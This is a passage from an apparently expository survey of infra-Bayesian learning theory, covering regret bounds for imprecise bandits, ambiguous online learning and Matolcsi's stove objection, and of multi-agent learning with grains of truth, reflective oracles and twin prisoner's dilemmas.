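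1. Whenever the agent takes a*, its expected loss is at most c, whatever Murphy picks. By the law of large numbers, the average loss from a* eventually stays below c + ε, for any positive ε.
2. From then on, the agent's favourite action also has an average loss below c + ε, because otherwise the agent would prefer a*.
3. If Murphy makes the favourite worse, its average rises, and the agent drops it when the average passes c + ε. No action can therefore cost the agent much more than c per round, except in the rare trials.
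4. The trials and the early rounds carry almost no weight for a patient agent, so its regret tends to zero.

Suppose lever 1 has an expected loss of at most 0.2 per pull and the law puts no restriction on lever 2. Murphy can lure the agent to lever 2 with 1,000 pulls of zero loss, then give every pull a loss of 1. After 250 of these, the agent has lost 250 in 1,250 pulls. Lever 2's average loss has reached 0.2, so the agent goes back to lever 1, and Murphy has gained nothing by the deception.

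This policy ignores the hypotheses, so the size of the class doesn't matter. For more complicated laws, Matolcsi uses the general fact that a countable class is learnable if all its finite subclasses are, because a more patient agent can consider more hypotheses. He reports that Kosoy has also proved learnability for laws with finitely many hidden states, if the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does.

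An agent with only a few actions can use an existing algorithm, Exp3, which is the version of Hedge for learners that see only the loss of the action they take. Exp3 never does much worse than always taking a*, and its bound gives an explicit rate. But the bound grows with the number of actions, and many problems have infinitely many.

### Many actions, few unknowns

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the example of a city that sets its traffic lights every morning. Residents of one neighbourhood drive to either the beach or the cinema, on separate roads, and a third road crosses both. The expected total number of these trips is fixed but unknown. The split between the two destinations can depend on the weather, the films or the lights, and drivers may change their habits abruptly once a red light lasts longer than some threshold.

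The loss is the time that drivers spend waiting. A driver meets a red light with a probability equal to the share of time it is red, and then waits for half its duration on average. If red and green last 30 seconds each, the average wait is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 seconds. With 20 seconds of red and 40 of green on the beach road, and the reverse on the cinema road, the average wait is 3.3 seconds on the way to the beach and 13.3 on the way to the cinema. Everyone might go to the cinema, so the equal setting has the better worst case. (It is also slightly better for drivers on the third road.)

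The usual algorithms for infinitely many actions require the loss to vary with the action in some regular way, which drivers' abrupt changes of habit rule out. Kosoy requires regularity only in the credal sets. In her main setting, linear equations determine which distributions each action allows, and the coefficients depend linearly on the unknown quantities. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, summarise her bound on the total regret over T rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, as

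Z² · (1/s + 1) · R · √(W·T).

- Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, roughly the number of unknown quantities the learner has to estimate.
- W is the dimension of the space in which the equations take their values, roughly the number of equations per action.
- R plays the part of a condition number, which measures how much small errors can grow in a calculation.
- s is the sine of the angle at which the credal set meets the boundary of the space of all distributions. At a shallow angle, a small error in an equation can move the worst distribution a long way. The factor 1/s + 1 is 3 at an angle of 30 degrees and 11 at about 6 degrees.

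Neither the number of actions nor the number of possible outcomes appears. Kosoy describes the tradeoff as a weaker notion of regret, which compares the learner's loss only with the lowest loss that the true law guarantees. If the residents always went to the beach, a planner who knew this could cut their wait to 3.3 seconds, but a learner that kept it at 7.5 seconds forever would still have no regret by this measure.

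Total regret grows much more slowly than √T if the best action's guarantee is better than the next-best one's by a definite gap. It then grows only as a power of ln T, and in some games with unknown payoffs as ln T itself. Between 10,000 and a million rounds, √T rises from 100 to 1,000, while ln T rises from 9.2 to 13.8. Algorithms like Exp3 have no such bound.

Kosoy's algorithm is a UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm, which means it acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data. The learner then either does well or soon gets evidence against that hypothesis. So the agent is optimistic about which law is true, though it is still pessimistic about what each law leaves open. The theorem bounds how many rounds the learner needs, but Kosoy leaves the amount of computation to later work.

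### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy then asked which classes of laws a learner can learn at a reasonable rate. They generalised the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary hypotheses. Their setting also covers problems with several steps, if we treat a policy for a whole episode as one action and everything that happens in the episode as one observation.

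The idea is that a learner can afford to do badly in a round if the round teaches it something. Suppose it has a forecast of what each action leads to. For an action a, let ℓ(a) be the loss it forecasts. For a hypothesis M, let v(M) be the lowest loss that M guarantees, and let d(a, M) be the distance from the forecast for a to the nearest distribution that M allows. Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. If the learner picks its action at random from a distribution p, and we value information at a price c, the quantity of interest is

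D(c) = min over p, max over M of { E[ℓ(a)] − v(M) − c · E[d(a, M)²] }.

The first two terms are the regret if M is true, and the last lowers the total when the evidence would distinguish M from the forecast. The coefficient at a given accuracy ε is the smallest value of max(D(c), 0) + cε² over all c, for the least favourable forecast. It is small if the learner can always choose actions so that any hypothesis under which it does badly would soon show up in the data.

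Their algorithm has a total regret of at most

2T · coefficient(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total squared error of the forecasts, α limits the total amount by which they underestimate the losses, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.001, β is at most 14.5 and α is at most about 540. If the coefficient equaled ε, regret would be at most about 0.13 per round. A million hypotheses would raise the bound on β only to 21.4.

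Learning with laws needs a separate limit α because a forecast can stay too optimistic while remaining compatible with the true law. For example, suppose the true law is that an action's loss is at most 0.3, and its actual loss is 0.2. A learner that keeps forecasting 0.1 is always too optimistic, but its forecast never conflicts with the law. Ordinary forecasts don't need this limit, because accurate ones can't be too optimistic for long.

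The forecasts come from a prediction market much like the one in logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts stray outside what it allows. A pessimistic bettor profits if losses are higher than forecast. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can own more than that total, so none can keep profiting forever, and the forecasts can't go on being wrong in ways that the bettors exploit.

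Appel and Kosoy also prove that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below the order of T^q for any q less than 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power, and accurate forecasting is possible, their algorithm achieves such a bound. The following rates, which don't account for forecasting, show a considerable gap between the two results.

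| How the coefficient shrinks | Regret of the algorithm | Regret no algorithm can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | the theorem gives no bound |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For Kosoy's linear setting, the general theory replaces Z² in her bound with Z, which makes the bound ten times smaller when there are ten unknown quantities. The theory also covers episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, where the law only partly determines the next state. It bounds regret over K episodes to the order of H√(S³AK), provided that at most 1 is at stake in each episode. For the algorithm of Tian and colleagues, regret is measured against the value of a game and grows as K^(2/3).

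Appel and Kosoy's bound has the better rate, but it becomes the lower of the two only after a very large number of episodes. This comparison puts both bounds on the same scale and ignores constants and logarithmic factors. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, Tian and colleagues' bound falls below the trivial limit of 1 per episode after about 40,000 episodes, and Appel and Kosoy's does so after about 400,000. Appel and Kosoy's bound falls below Tian and colleagues' after about 40 million.

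Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, unlike Tian and colleagues' algorithm, Exp3 and the simple policy for infra-bandits. An efficient algorithm with √K regret exists for a learner that sees its opponent's actions, but Appel and Kosoy consider that assumption unnatural when the opponent stands for everything the learner can't model. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve √K regret without seeing those actions.

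### Learning what is possible

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) removes probabilities and losses from the problem. In each round, the learner sees a situation, predicts a set of possible answers, and then sees the actual answer. A hypothesis specifies which answers are possible in each situation. In Kosoy's example of a moving car, physics limits where the car can be a moment later, and the driver chooses among those places.

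A predicted set of answers counts as correct if it contains the actual answer and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. The learner is overconfident if the set omits the actual answer, and underconfident if it includes something ruled out. A single observed answer is enough to detect overconfidence but not underconfidence.

Suppose there is an endless row of lamps. One is always on, and each of the others may be on or off whenever somebody looks. In every round, the learner predicts the state of one lamp. It is underconfident if it predicts "on or off" for the lamp that is always on, and overconfident if it predicts "on" for a lamp that turns out to be off. A sensible learner might predict "on or off" for each lamp until it has seen that lamp on 100 times and never off, and then predict "on". In 10,000 rounds, it is underconfident at most 100 times, always about the same lamp. An adversary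 needs 101 rounds to make it overconfident once, so this happens at most 99 times. The learner therefore makes at most 199 mistakes. Kosoy's theorem implies that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than 100.

Kosoy proves that, for any class with a finite number of possible answers, the best guaranteed number of mistakes over T rounds either stays below a constant, grows roughly as √T, or equals T. In the usual theory, where each situation has a single correct answer, only the first and last can occur.

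The learner's guarantee depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes an adversary can force by contradicting the learner while keeping at least one hypothesis consistent with all the answers. If we treat the whole set of possible answers as the thing to predict, an infinite Littlestone dimension means the learner may be wrong in every round. If the dimension is finite, the learner can keep its mistakes to roughly √T over T rounds. Kosoy defines a second dimension for ambiguous predictions, and if that is finite too, it is exactly the number of mistakes the best learner makes.

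Even for finite classes, ambiguity can greatly increase the number of mistakes an adversary can force. A learner with 1,000 ordinary hypotheses can always keep to at most nine mistakes. If the learner instead knows only that one of 1,000 lamps is always on, an adversary can force 999 mistakes in a million rounds.

The algorithm that achieves the exact minimum must compute a dimension for every possible prediction and every possible answer to it, which is rarely practical. The algorithm that makes roughly √T mistakes keeps a weight for each hypothesis, as Hedge does, and is fast if the list of hypotheses is short. It raises a hypothesis's weight each time the learner would have been underconfident if that hypothesis were true. Both algorithms require one of the hypotheses to be true, meaning that it allows every answer that occurs. Kosoy's first attempts to drop this requirement suggest that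 the standard methods don't work here.

### An agent that runs

None of this work involved a running agent. Aryal and colleagues programmed the first one, which handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting states. It stores only the corner points of its sets of affine measures, which is enough because the update rule never creates new corners. When they gave the agent a single distribution over ordinary hypotheses instead of a set, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

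In Aryal and colleagues' first test of Knightian uncertainty, the infra-Bayesian agent knows that pulling lever 1 gives a loss of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and pulling lever 2 does so with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The probabilities may change at every step, for any reason. The agent always pulls lever 2, because its worst-case probability of loss is 0.6, compared with 0.7 for lever 1. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Some of these pull lever 1, and in the worst case they lose an average of 0.5 more per pull than they would with the other lever. For the infra-Bayesian agent, the corresponding figure is 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would also pull lever 2, since its expected loss would be 0.5 for lever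 1 and 0.4 for lever 2.

The agent never switches to lever 1, even if lever 1 does better year after year. Its regret against the best lever in the true environment can therefore grow linearly, by up to 0.3 per pull, although it has no regret against its law. Aryal and colleagues defend this behavior by arguing that an adversary might make lever 1 look attractive and then punish the agent for choosing it. That can't be the whole justification, because the simple policy for infra-bandits can try the attractive lever, go back when it gets worse, and lose almost nothing in the long run. The agent is stuck because its only hypothesis is one very broad law. It could learn if it also had narrower hypotheses, such as "lever 1's average loss is at most 0.4 per pull".

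In another experiment, one lever gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a safe world, only these rewards matter. In a risky world, the better lever also occasionally causes a catastrophe with a loss of about 1,000. The agent can carry on as before after a catastrophe, so this isn't a trap in the earlier sense. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, and ordinary probabilities for everything else. The Bayesian agents below always take the action with the lowest expected loss for the current step.

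| Worlds in the test | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% safe | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 99% safe | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior, hardly helps the Bayesian with the wrong prior. That agent still has a catastrophe in 64.5 per cent of runs.

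This caution leads to high regret in safe worlds. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to the regret, so a median of 39.6 means that the agent typically pulled the worse lever 99 times out of 100.

The wrong prior in this comparison is also extreme. The figures for risky worlds fit a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. At that rate, the lever that is better by 0.4 a pull in a safe world is worse by 9.6 a pull in a risky one, so the two levers have equal expected value when the probability of a risky world is 4 per cent. A Bayesian that started at 10 per cent would therefore usually have avoided the same lever too, once it knew which one it was. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage that nobody had to choose this probability, but its designers still had to decide not to assign one to the uncertainty about risk.

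Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with 1 dollar in the transparent box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the closed one. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is q, the predictor fills the closed box with probability p(2q − 1) + 1 − q. The agent's expected payoff in dollars is

10 · [p(2q − 1) + 1 − q] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10q + p(20q − 11).

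This rises with p if 20q is greater than 11, so one-boxing is best when the accuracy q is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best when it is below. The agent chose correctly in both cases. But the programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that the program can represent such a problem, but not that an agent could discover the predictor on its own.

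### Unexplained good fortune

Matolcsi raises a more basic objection. Low regret against a law limits the agent's loss to about what the law guarantees. If the environment is much more favorable than that, the agent can waste the difference and still meet the guarantee.

This leaves room for the absurd policy that plays a bad action as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. Suppose the bad action adds a loss of 1, the good action adds none, and each observation of 1 adds a loss of 10. The policy then has low regret against every infra-bandit, as it had against every ordinary bandit. If the law stops Murphy from showing 1 almost every time, he can't keep up the alternation for long. If the law allows it, Murphy prefers to show 1 every time, because the agent then loses 10 per step. Alternating would trick the agent into the bad action, but the agent would lose only 5 + 1 = 6 per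 step on average. So the guarantee permits the policy, even though it loses an avoidable 1 per step forever in a world that really does alternate.

A richer class of laws helps, even if none of them describes the world completely. Matolcsi returns to the sequence with a 1 at every square-free position and a 0 elsewhere. He adds a law that requires a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9, the two smallest squares above 1, and allows anything at the others. Murphy can then show 1 at two thirds of the positions, for an average loss of 6.67 a step. About 60.8 per cent of numbers are square-free, so the average loss on the true sequence is 6.08. If a policy always played the bad action on the true sequence, Murphy could make it lose 7.08 a step by producing that sequence, which the law allows. The policy would then have a regret of 0.41 a step against the law, so a policy that learns the class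 can't always play the bad action there.

However, the law has to be accurate enough to rule out the absurd policy. If it covered only the multiples of 4, Murphy could show 1 at three quarters of the positions, for a loss of 7.5. He would then have no reason to produce the square-free sequence, and the absurd policy would again be permissible. This happens when the good fortune that the law leaves unexplained is greater than the loss from the mistake.

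In Matolcsi's illustration of the problem, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand. It expects everything it has no law about to go as badly as possible, and for a while it does. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. Together these are worth more to it than an unburned hand, so they can't be a trick to make it touch the stove. The agent has no plan for such luck, and its theory no longer gives it a reason to avoid touching the stove.

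In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy replied that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, to test a hypothesis under which touching it is sometimes good. Kosoy added that people who played with chemicals may have looked just as foolish before they discovered chemistry. Matolcsi objected that the agent in his story has already finished exploring the stove, and that it seems odd for a change in the weather to undo what it learned.

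Kosoy conceded that a regret bound alone doesn't rule this out, though she expected natural algorithms to touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured it. She then tried a stricter requirement, that a policy remain best when a little noise is added to the law. Noise makes good fortune possible, which gives the agent a reason to prepare for it. But a policy that takes a slightly costly action after every pleasant observation can pass even this test, under a more specific law in which the costly action brings about further pleasant observations. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that touching the stove has no benefit anywhere, so it may have to keep trying occasionally. That seems a fair defence of rare experiments, but it doesn't explain why pleasant observations should trigger them.

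A law that also limited how bad everything else can be might solve the problem. For example, the law might be that the stove always burns and that all other events together do at most a certain amount of harm on average. Such a law could explain pleasant weather. Matolcsi found no good way to state one, because it has to specify the period for the average. "At least 35 good observations in every 100" is a proper law, but a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations will violate any such law, whatever the period.

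Averaging over the agent's whole life doesn't work either. The length of that life depends on the discount γ, and a hypothesis can't depend on γ, because learnability means that regret against a fixed law vanishes as γ tends to 1. Suppose we allowed the hypothesis that a stove burns people 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turns things to gold. However patient the agent was, it would have to spend about half its effective lifetime touching the stove to test this, which at γ = 0.999 means 500 burns.

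Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves on the classical theory, but that its laws may need to be very detailed to rule out foolish behaviour. He doubts that anyone can say which classes of laws are detailed enough and still fit in a realistic agent. Kosoy thinks a rich and manageable prior probably exists. She argues that a version of the Solomonoff prior restricted to fast programs almost qualifies, and that it fails only because of intricate limits on computation that a slightly different prior might avoid. She also points to deep learning, where simple algorithms do well in very different domains, and expects this to have a mathematical explanation.

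### Ideal agents and trained ones

Matolcsi also doubts that we can learn much about the AI systems people train from a theory of ideal agents, though he agrees that we can in some cases. Nobody fully understands the neural network inside the chess program AlphaZero, but the program plays roughly as a perfect search of all possible games would. If we prove that perfect play avoids some simple checkmate, we have reason to expect AlphaZero to avoid it too.

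But Matolcsi doesn't expect the first AI systems that could overpower humanity to be close enough to any ideal for such arguments to work. He compares them to Napoleon, who had goals, responded to evidence and prepared for bad outcomes. A better mathematical understanding of how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would hardly have helped the British generals predict him, or his schoolteacher raise him as a peaceful citizen. Matolcsi expects powerful AI to be a collection of makeshift rules, as Napoleon was, but stranger. Writing in 2023, he also found almost no useful properties that anyone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI.

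Kosoy accepts that real systems will at best approximate the theory, but thinks viewing them as approximations will still give useful insights. People might also come to build AI on principles they understand, or discover in what sense deep learning already approximates an ideal. She thinks working out the mathematics is a better way to make progress than informal argument, at least while mathematical understanding is still so shallow.

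The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 partly answer Matolcsi's complaint by giving explicit rates for classes of laws that leave much of the world unspecified. But they hold for particular algorithms, some of them too slow to run, and none of the bounds shows that a trained neural network has low regret against any interesting class. His doubt therefore seems justified when the aim is to predict a given system's behaviour. It applies less to the impossibility results, which hold for every learner. In the game with the lamps, for example, a neural network can't guarantee substantially fewer than √T mistakes, and randomising would help it by at most a constant factor.

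## Can agents that learn about each other hold true models of each other?

In many environments, the main thing an agent can't model is other agents that are learning about it. A law can leave their behaviour unspecified, but hypotheses that describe them exactly would let the agent predict them. Since the early 1990s, game theorists have studied whether several learners can have such hypotheses about each other at once.

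### What mutual models would achieve

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the central theorem in 1993. Players repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own losses, sees everyone's moves after every round and discounts later losses. It has a prior over the others' policies and plays a best response to that prior. Suppose each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to the policies the others actually use. Then, for any positive ε, from some time on every player's forecasts are within ε of the truth, and the players behave almost exactly as in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In such an equilibrium, no player could lower its expected loss by more than ε by changing only its own policy. The theorem doesn't assume that anyone tries to play an equilibrium.

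The proof starts from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which implies that each player's forecasts become accurate for the moves that will actually occur. Players may still be wrong about how the others would respond to a move that nobody makes. But because everyone knows their own losses and sees every move, these errors don't prevent the observed play from being that of a true equilibrium. If Ann keeps her policy because she wrongly expects Bob to punish any change, Bob's policy can be replaced in the proof by one that would punish it and otherwise looks the same, which gives an equilibrium with the same observed play.

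Small classes that satisfy the condition are easy to find. Leike and colleagues give one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy in it cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One policy has no set round and defects only after the other player does. Suppose Ann is sure Bob will defect from round 10. With the losses from the tit-for-tat example and γ above 1/2, she does best to cooperate up to round 8 and defect from round 9, which is a policy in the class. Her best response is in the class whatever her prior, so two such players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

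If tit-for-tat is added to this class, the class may no longer contain a player's best response. After a round in which both players defected, no policy in the enlarged class would cooperate. But if Ann thinks that Bob may be playing tit-for-tat, she has a reason to cooperate. Cooperating once would raise her loss in that round from 0.8 to 1, but could then lower it to 0.4 in every later round, so it is the better choice if she is patient enough.

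### The regress in matching pennies

In each round of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they differ. The loser gets a loss of 1 and the winner a loss of 0.

Suppose Ann and Bob each start out believing that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias. If Bob has played heads in 7 of the first 10 rounds, Ann gives heads a probability of 8/12 in the next round and plays heads. She always plays whichever side Bob has played more often, and he plays whichever side she has played less often, so neither behaves like a coin. In the long run each becomes confident that the other is a nearly fair coin, though anyone who knew their rules could predict almost every move.

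We could add Ann's actual policy to Bob's hypothesis class. Once convinced of it, Bob would play whichever side he had played less often and win nearly every round. But this new policy isn't in Ann's class. If we add it, her mixture and best response change, and the new best response may be missing from Bob's class. Meulemans and colleagues describe this circularity as the core of the problem. A suitable class must contain the best responses of players who use it as their hypothesis class. The class of all policies contains them, but it is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability.

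### Two impossibility theorems

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that no class can meet four reasonable-looking conditions in games like matching pennies. The theorem covers games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who moves without randomising can guarantee less than one who sees the opponent's move first. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give the conditions roughly as follows:

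- Learnability: every player learns to predict the others.
- Caution and symmetry: making a simple change to a policy in the class, such as swapping the names of the actions, gives another policy in the class.
- Purity: for every policy in the class that randomises, there is a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed positive probability.
- Consistency: every player always has a nearly best response in the class.

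The conflict is easiest to see when all the policies are deterministic. Suppose Ann's best-response policy is in the class. By symmetry, the class also contains the policy that always plays the opposite of what Ann's policy would play after the same history. If Bob uses this policy, Ann loses every round. But if she had learned to predict him, a best response would win every round. The purity condition extends the argument to classes that allow some randomising.

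Dean Foster and Peyton Young described a different kind of obstacle in 2001. They changed the players' losses by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. A player who minimises expected loss has a reason to randomise only if two actions have exactly the same expected loss, and after such a change the probability of an exact tie is zero. The players therefore don't randomise in matching pennies, but if they could predict each other, the one about to lose would switch actions. Foster and Young concluded that, for almost all such changes, rational players fail to learn to predict each other and don't approach a Nash equilibrium.

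### How a reflective oracle answers a question about itself

A solution needs players to randomise when exactly indifferent and to reason about each other without endless simulation. Reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, allow both.

A query to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and "no" if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. The program may itself consult the oracle.

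Suppose the contrary program now asks the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 0.3. It outputs 0 if the oracle answers "yes" and 1 if the oracle answers "no". The table shows which answers the rules require for different probabilities of "yes".

| Probability that the oracle says "yes" | Probability that the program outputs 1 | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always "yes" |
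| 0.5 | 0.5 | always "yes" |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | any answer, or a random one |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | always "no" |
| 1 | 0 | always "no" |

Only 0.7 is consistent with its own consequences, so it is a fixed point. An oracle that had to give definite answers could choose only 0 or 1, and choosing either would require it to choose the other. An oracle that randomises can also choose values in between, including 0.7, where the required answer switches from "yes" to "no". Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that an oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once, even though the answers depend on each other. Their proof generalises the argument that Nash equilibria exist.

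The connection with games is direct. Suppose that Ann and Bob play one round of matching pennies, and each has a program containing the other's code. Ann's program asks the oracle whether heads is better for her than tails, and plays accordingly. To put this into the required form, Leike and colleagues use an auxiliary program that outputs 1 with probability

(1 + ℓ(tails) − ℓ(heads)) / 2,

where ℓ is the expected loss of each action. This is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. Bob's program does the same for him.

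If Ann played heads with a probability above 1/2, tails would be better for Bob, so he would play tails every time. Tails would then be better for Ann, and she would never play heads, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle must therefore answer "yes" half the time to both Ann's question and Bob's. They play the game's only Nash equilibrium, and neither program has to run the other.

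### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable. For each question put to that oracle, a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's answer, though there may never be a way to tell how close the current guess is.

The program lists all queries and works in stages. At stage k, it looks for answers to the first k queries, with probabilities in steps of 1/2ᵏ. It tests them by running the programs in those queries for at most k steps and checking whether the results contradict the answers. If there is no contradiction, it goes on to stage k + 1 and refines the answers slightly. If no refinement works, it goes back and tries other answers. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, so the program revises each stage's answers only finitely often, and the answers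 converge to those of a reflective oracle. The method is impractical because there are already about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers at stage 10.

The random answers also limit what programs can learn from the oracle. For example, a program can't use the oracle to decide which programs eventually stop, because it could then calculate the oracle's answers and contradict them.

### A class that contains its own best responses

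The hypothesis class can consist of all policies that a randomising program can compute with access to such an oracle. This class includes every ordinary computable policy. Leike and colleagues showed that it also includes the policies of Bayesian agents whose priors cover the class.

A program may run forever without choosing an action, which normally makes it impossible to list exactly the programs that define policies. The oracle solves this by also answering questions about programs that never stop, as if the missing probability belonged to one of the actions. Every program then defines a policy, and an agent can have a prior over all of them. The agent can use the oracle to calculate the prior's predictions and each action's expected loss as precisely as it likes. Precision alone can't settle an exact tie, but the oracle can break it at random. The resulting best response is also a program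 with access to the oracle, so the prior includes it.

Wyeth and colleagues add that the 2016 work did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In any computable repeated game with known losses, Bayesian players with suitable priors over this class come to play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, very impatient players eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability in each round.

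These players randomise even though a Bayesian always has a deterministic best response, because usually no program with access to the oracle can compute that response. Doing so would require detecting exact ties. The class avoids Nachbar's theorem for the same reason. In an ordinary class, one can make a policy deterministic by always taking its most likely action and settling ties by a fixed rule. Here the resulting policy can fall outside the class. For example, suppose a policy queries the oracle in round t for the action that the t-th program on a list would take, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one takes an action in some round that this policy never takes in that round. The purity condition therefore fails, while the other three hold.

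Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the class is countable and can't accommodate losses drawn from a continuous range. When a program can compute the losses, the oracle's answers already take them into account and can make two actions exactly equal in value. This reply is legitimate, but it relies heavily on the oracle, whose consistency ensures that there is a probability at which both players are indifferent. The players don't find that probability by ordinary calculation.

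### Games that the players don't know

Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own losses for every combination of moves. If they have to learn their losses from experience, a grain of truth is no longer enough.

Leike and colleagues give an example in which Ann and Bob play matching pennies without knowing the game, or even that there is another player. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever and Bob always plays heads, so Bob loses two thirds of the rounds. Bob gives the true environment a positive probability, but he assigns a probability of, say, 0.9 to one in which any departure from heads leads to a loss of 1 forever. Departing then has an expected loss of at least 0.9, compared with about 0.67 for continuing to play heads. While he plays heads, both hypotheses predict the same observations, so he never finds out that he could win every round. A similar prior keeps Ann from switching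 to heads every time, which would also win every round against Bob.

This can happen in any game. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policies the players follow, there are beliefs that make each policy a best response and that the players' experience never contradicts. So if their losses are initially unknown, we can infer almost nothing from accurate forecasts alone about whether the players behave sensibly.

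Thompson sampling solves part of the problem by exploring more. Each player repeatedly draws an environment from its posterior and acts as if it were the true one, keeping to each draw long enough to cover most of the future it cares about. Leike and colleagues show that if all the players do this in a computable game, then for every positive ε, the probability that any given player's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1. With a limit-computable oracle, the players' policies are limit-computable too. Wyeth and colleagues prove that with suitable priors these policies belong to the class, so the players can model each other correctly from the start.

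The theorem compares each policy with the best one from the current history onwards. A player who has fallen into a trap therefore counts as playing a best response if nothing can improve its situation, so an equilibrium in this sense can include a loss of 1 forever. The players may also remain wrong about parts of the game they no longer visit. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

### Agents that predict their own actions

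All these players keep their beliefs about the world separate from their own choices. Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose hypotheses describe both. They call such a hypothesis a universe. It gives probabilities for the agent's next action and next observation. The agent updates its weights on universes after each observation and each of its own actions.

To choose, the agent considers each possible action, updates on having taken it, and predicts what will follow. An embedded best response is a policy that minimises the expected loss under these predictions. The predictions are defined only if every action has positive probability under the agent's mixture after every history.

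One round of the prisoner's dilemma is an example. In the paper's version, converted to losses between 0 and 1, each player loses 1/3 if both cooperate and 2/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses 0 and the other loses 1. An agent considers two universes equally likely. In the first, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1. In both universes the two moves are independent.

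If the agent cooperates, this is evidence for the first universe and raises the probability that the other player cooperates to 0.82, while defecting lowers it to 0.18. The expected loss is 0.45 for cooperating and 0.55 for defecting, so the agent cooperates. An agent that didn't treat its own choice as evidence would put the probability that the other player cooperates at 0.5 either way. It would expect a loss of 0.67 from cooperating and 0.33 from defecting, so it would defect.

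In this example, the agent loses its reason to cooperate as it gains experience. Once it is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in the first universe, it puts the probability that the other player cooperates at about 0.90 if the agent itself cooperates and 0.89 if it defects, so it defects. The agent's choice can be useful evidence about the other player only while the agent is uncertain about something that affects both of them.

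### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The connection is strongest when the other player is an exact copy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent learns that its opponent runs the same decision procedure in the same situation. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because defecting reduces the agent's loss by 1/3 whatever the twin does. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating because the twin will make the same choice as the agent, so the agent's loss is 1/3 if it cooperates and 2/3 if it defects.

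Meulemans and colleagues also ask whether agents would learn this without being told that they are twins. In their example, two identical agents play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Each gives a prior weight of α to the hypothesis that the other uses exactly the same policy as it does. Otherwise, it assumes that the two policies are independent draws from the same distribution. Let mₖ be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution defects in each of the first k rounds, given that the other player does too. After k rounds in which both players defected, the probability that the other is a copy is

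α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

Both hypotheses must account for the agent's own moves, but only the second needs a separate explanation for why the other player made the same moves. With these losses, the agent cooperates once the probability that the other player is a copy exceeds 1/2.

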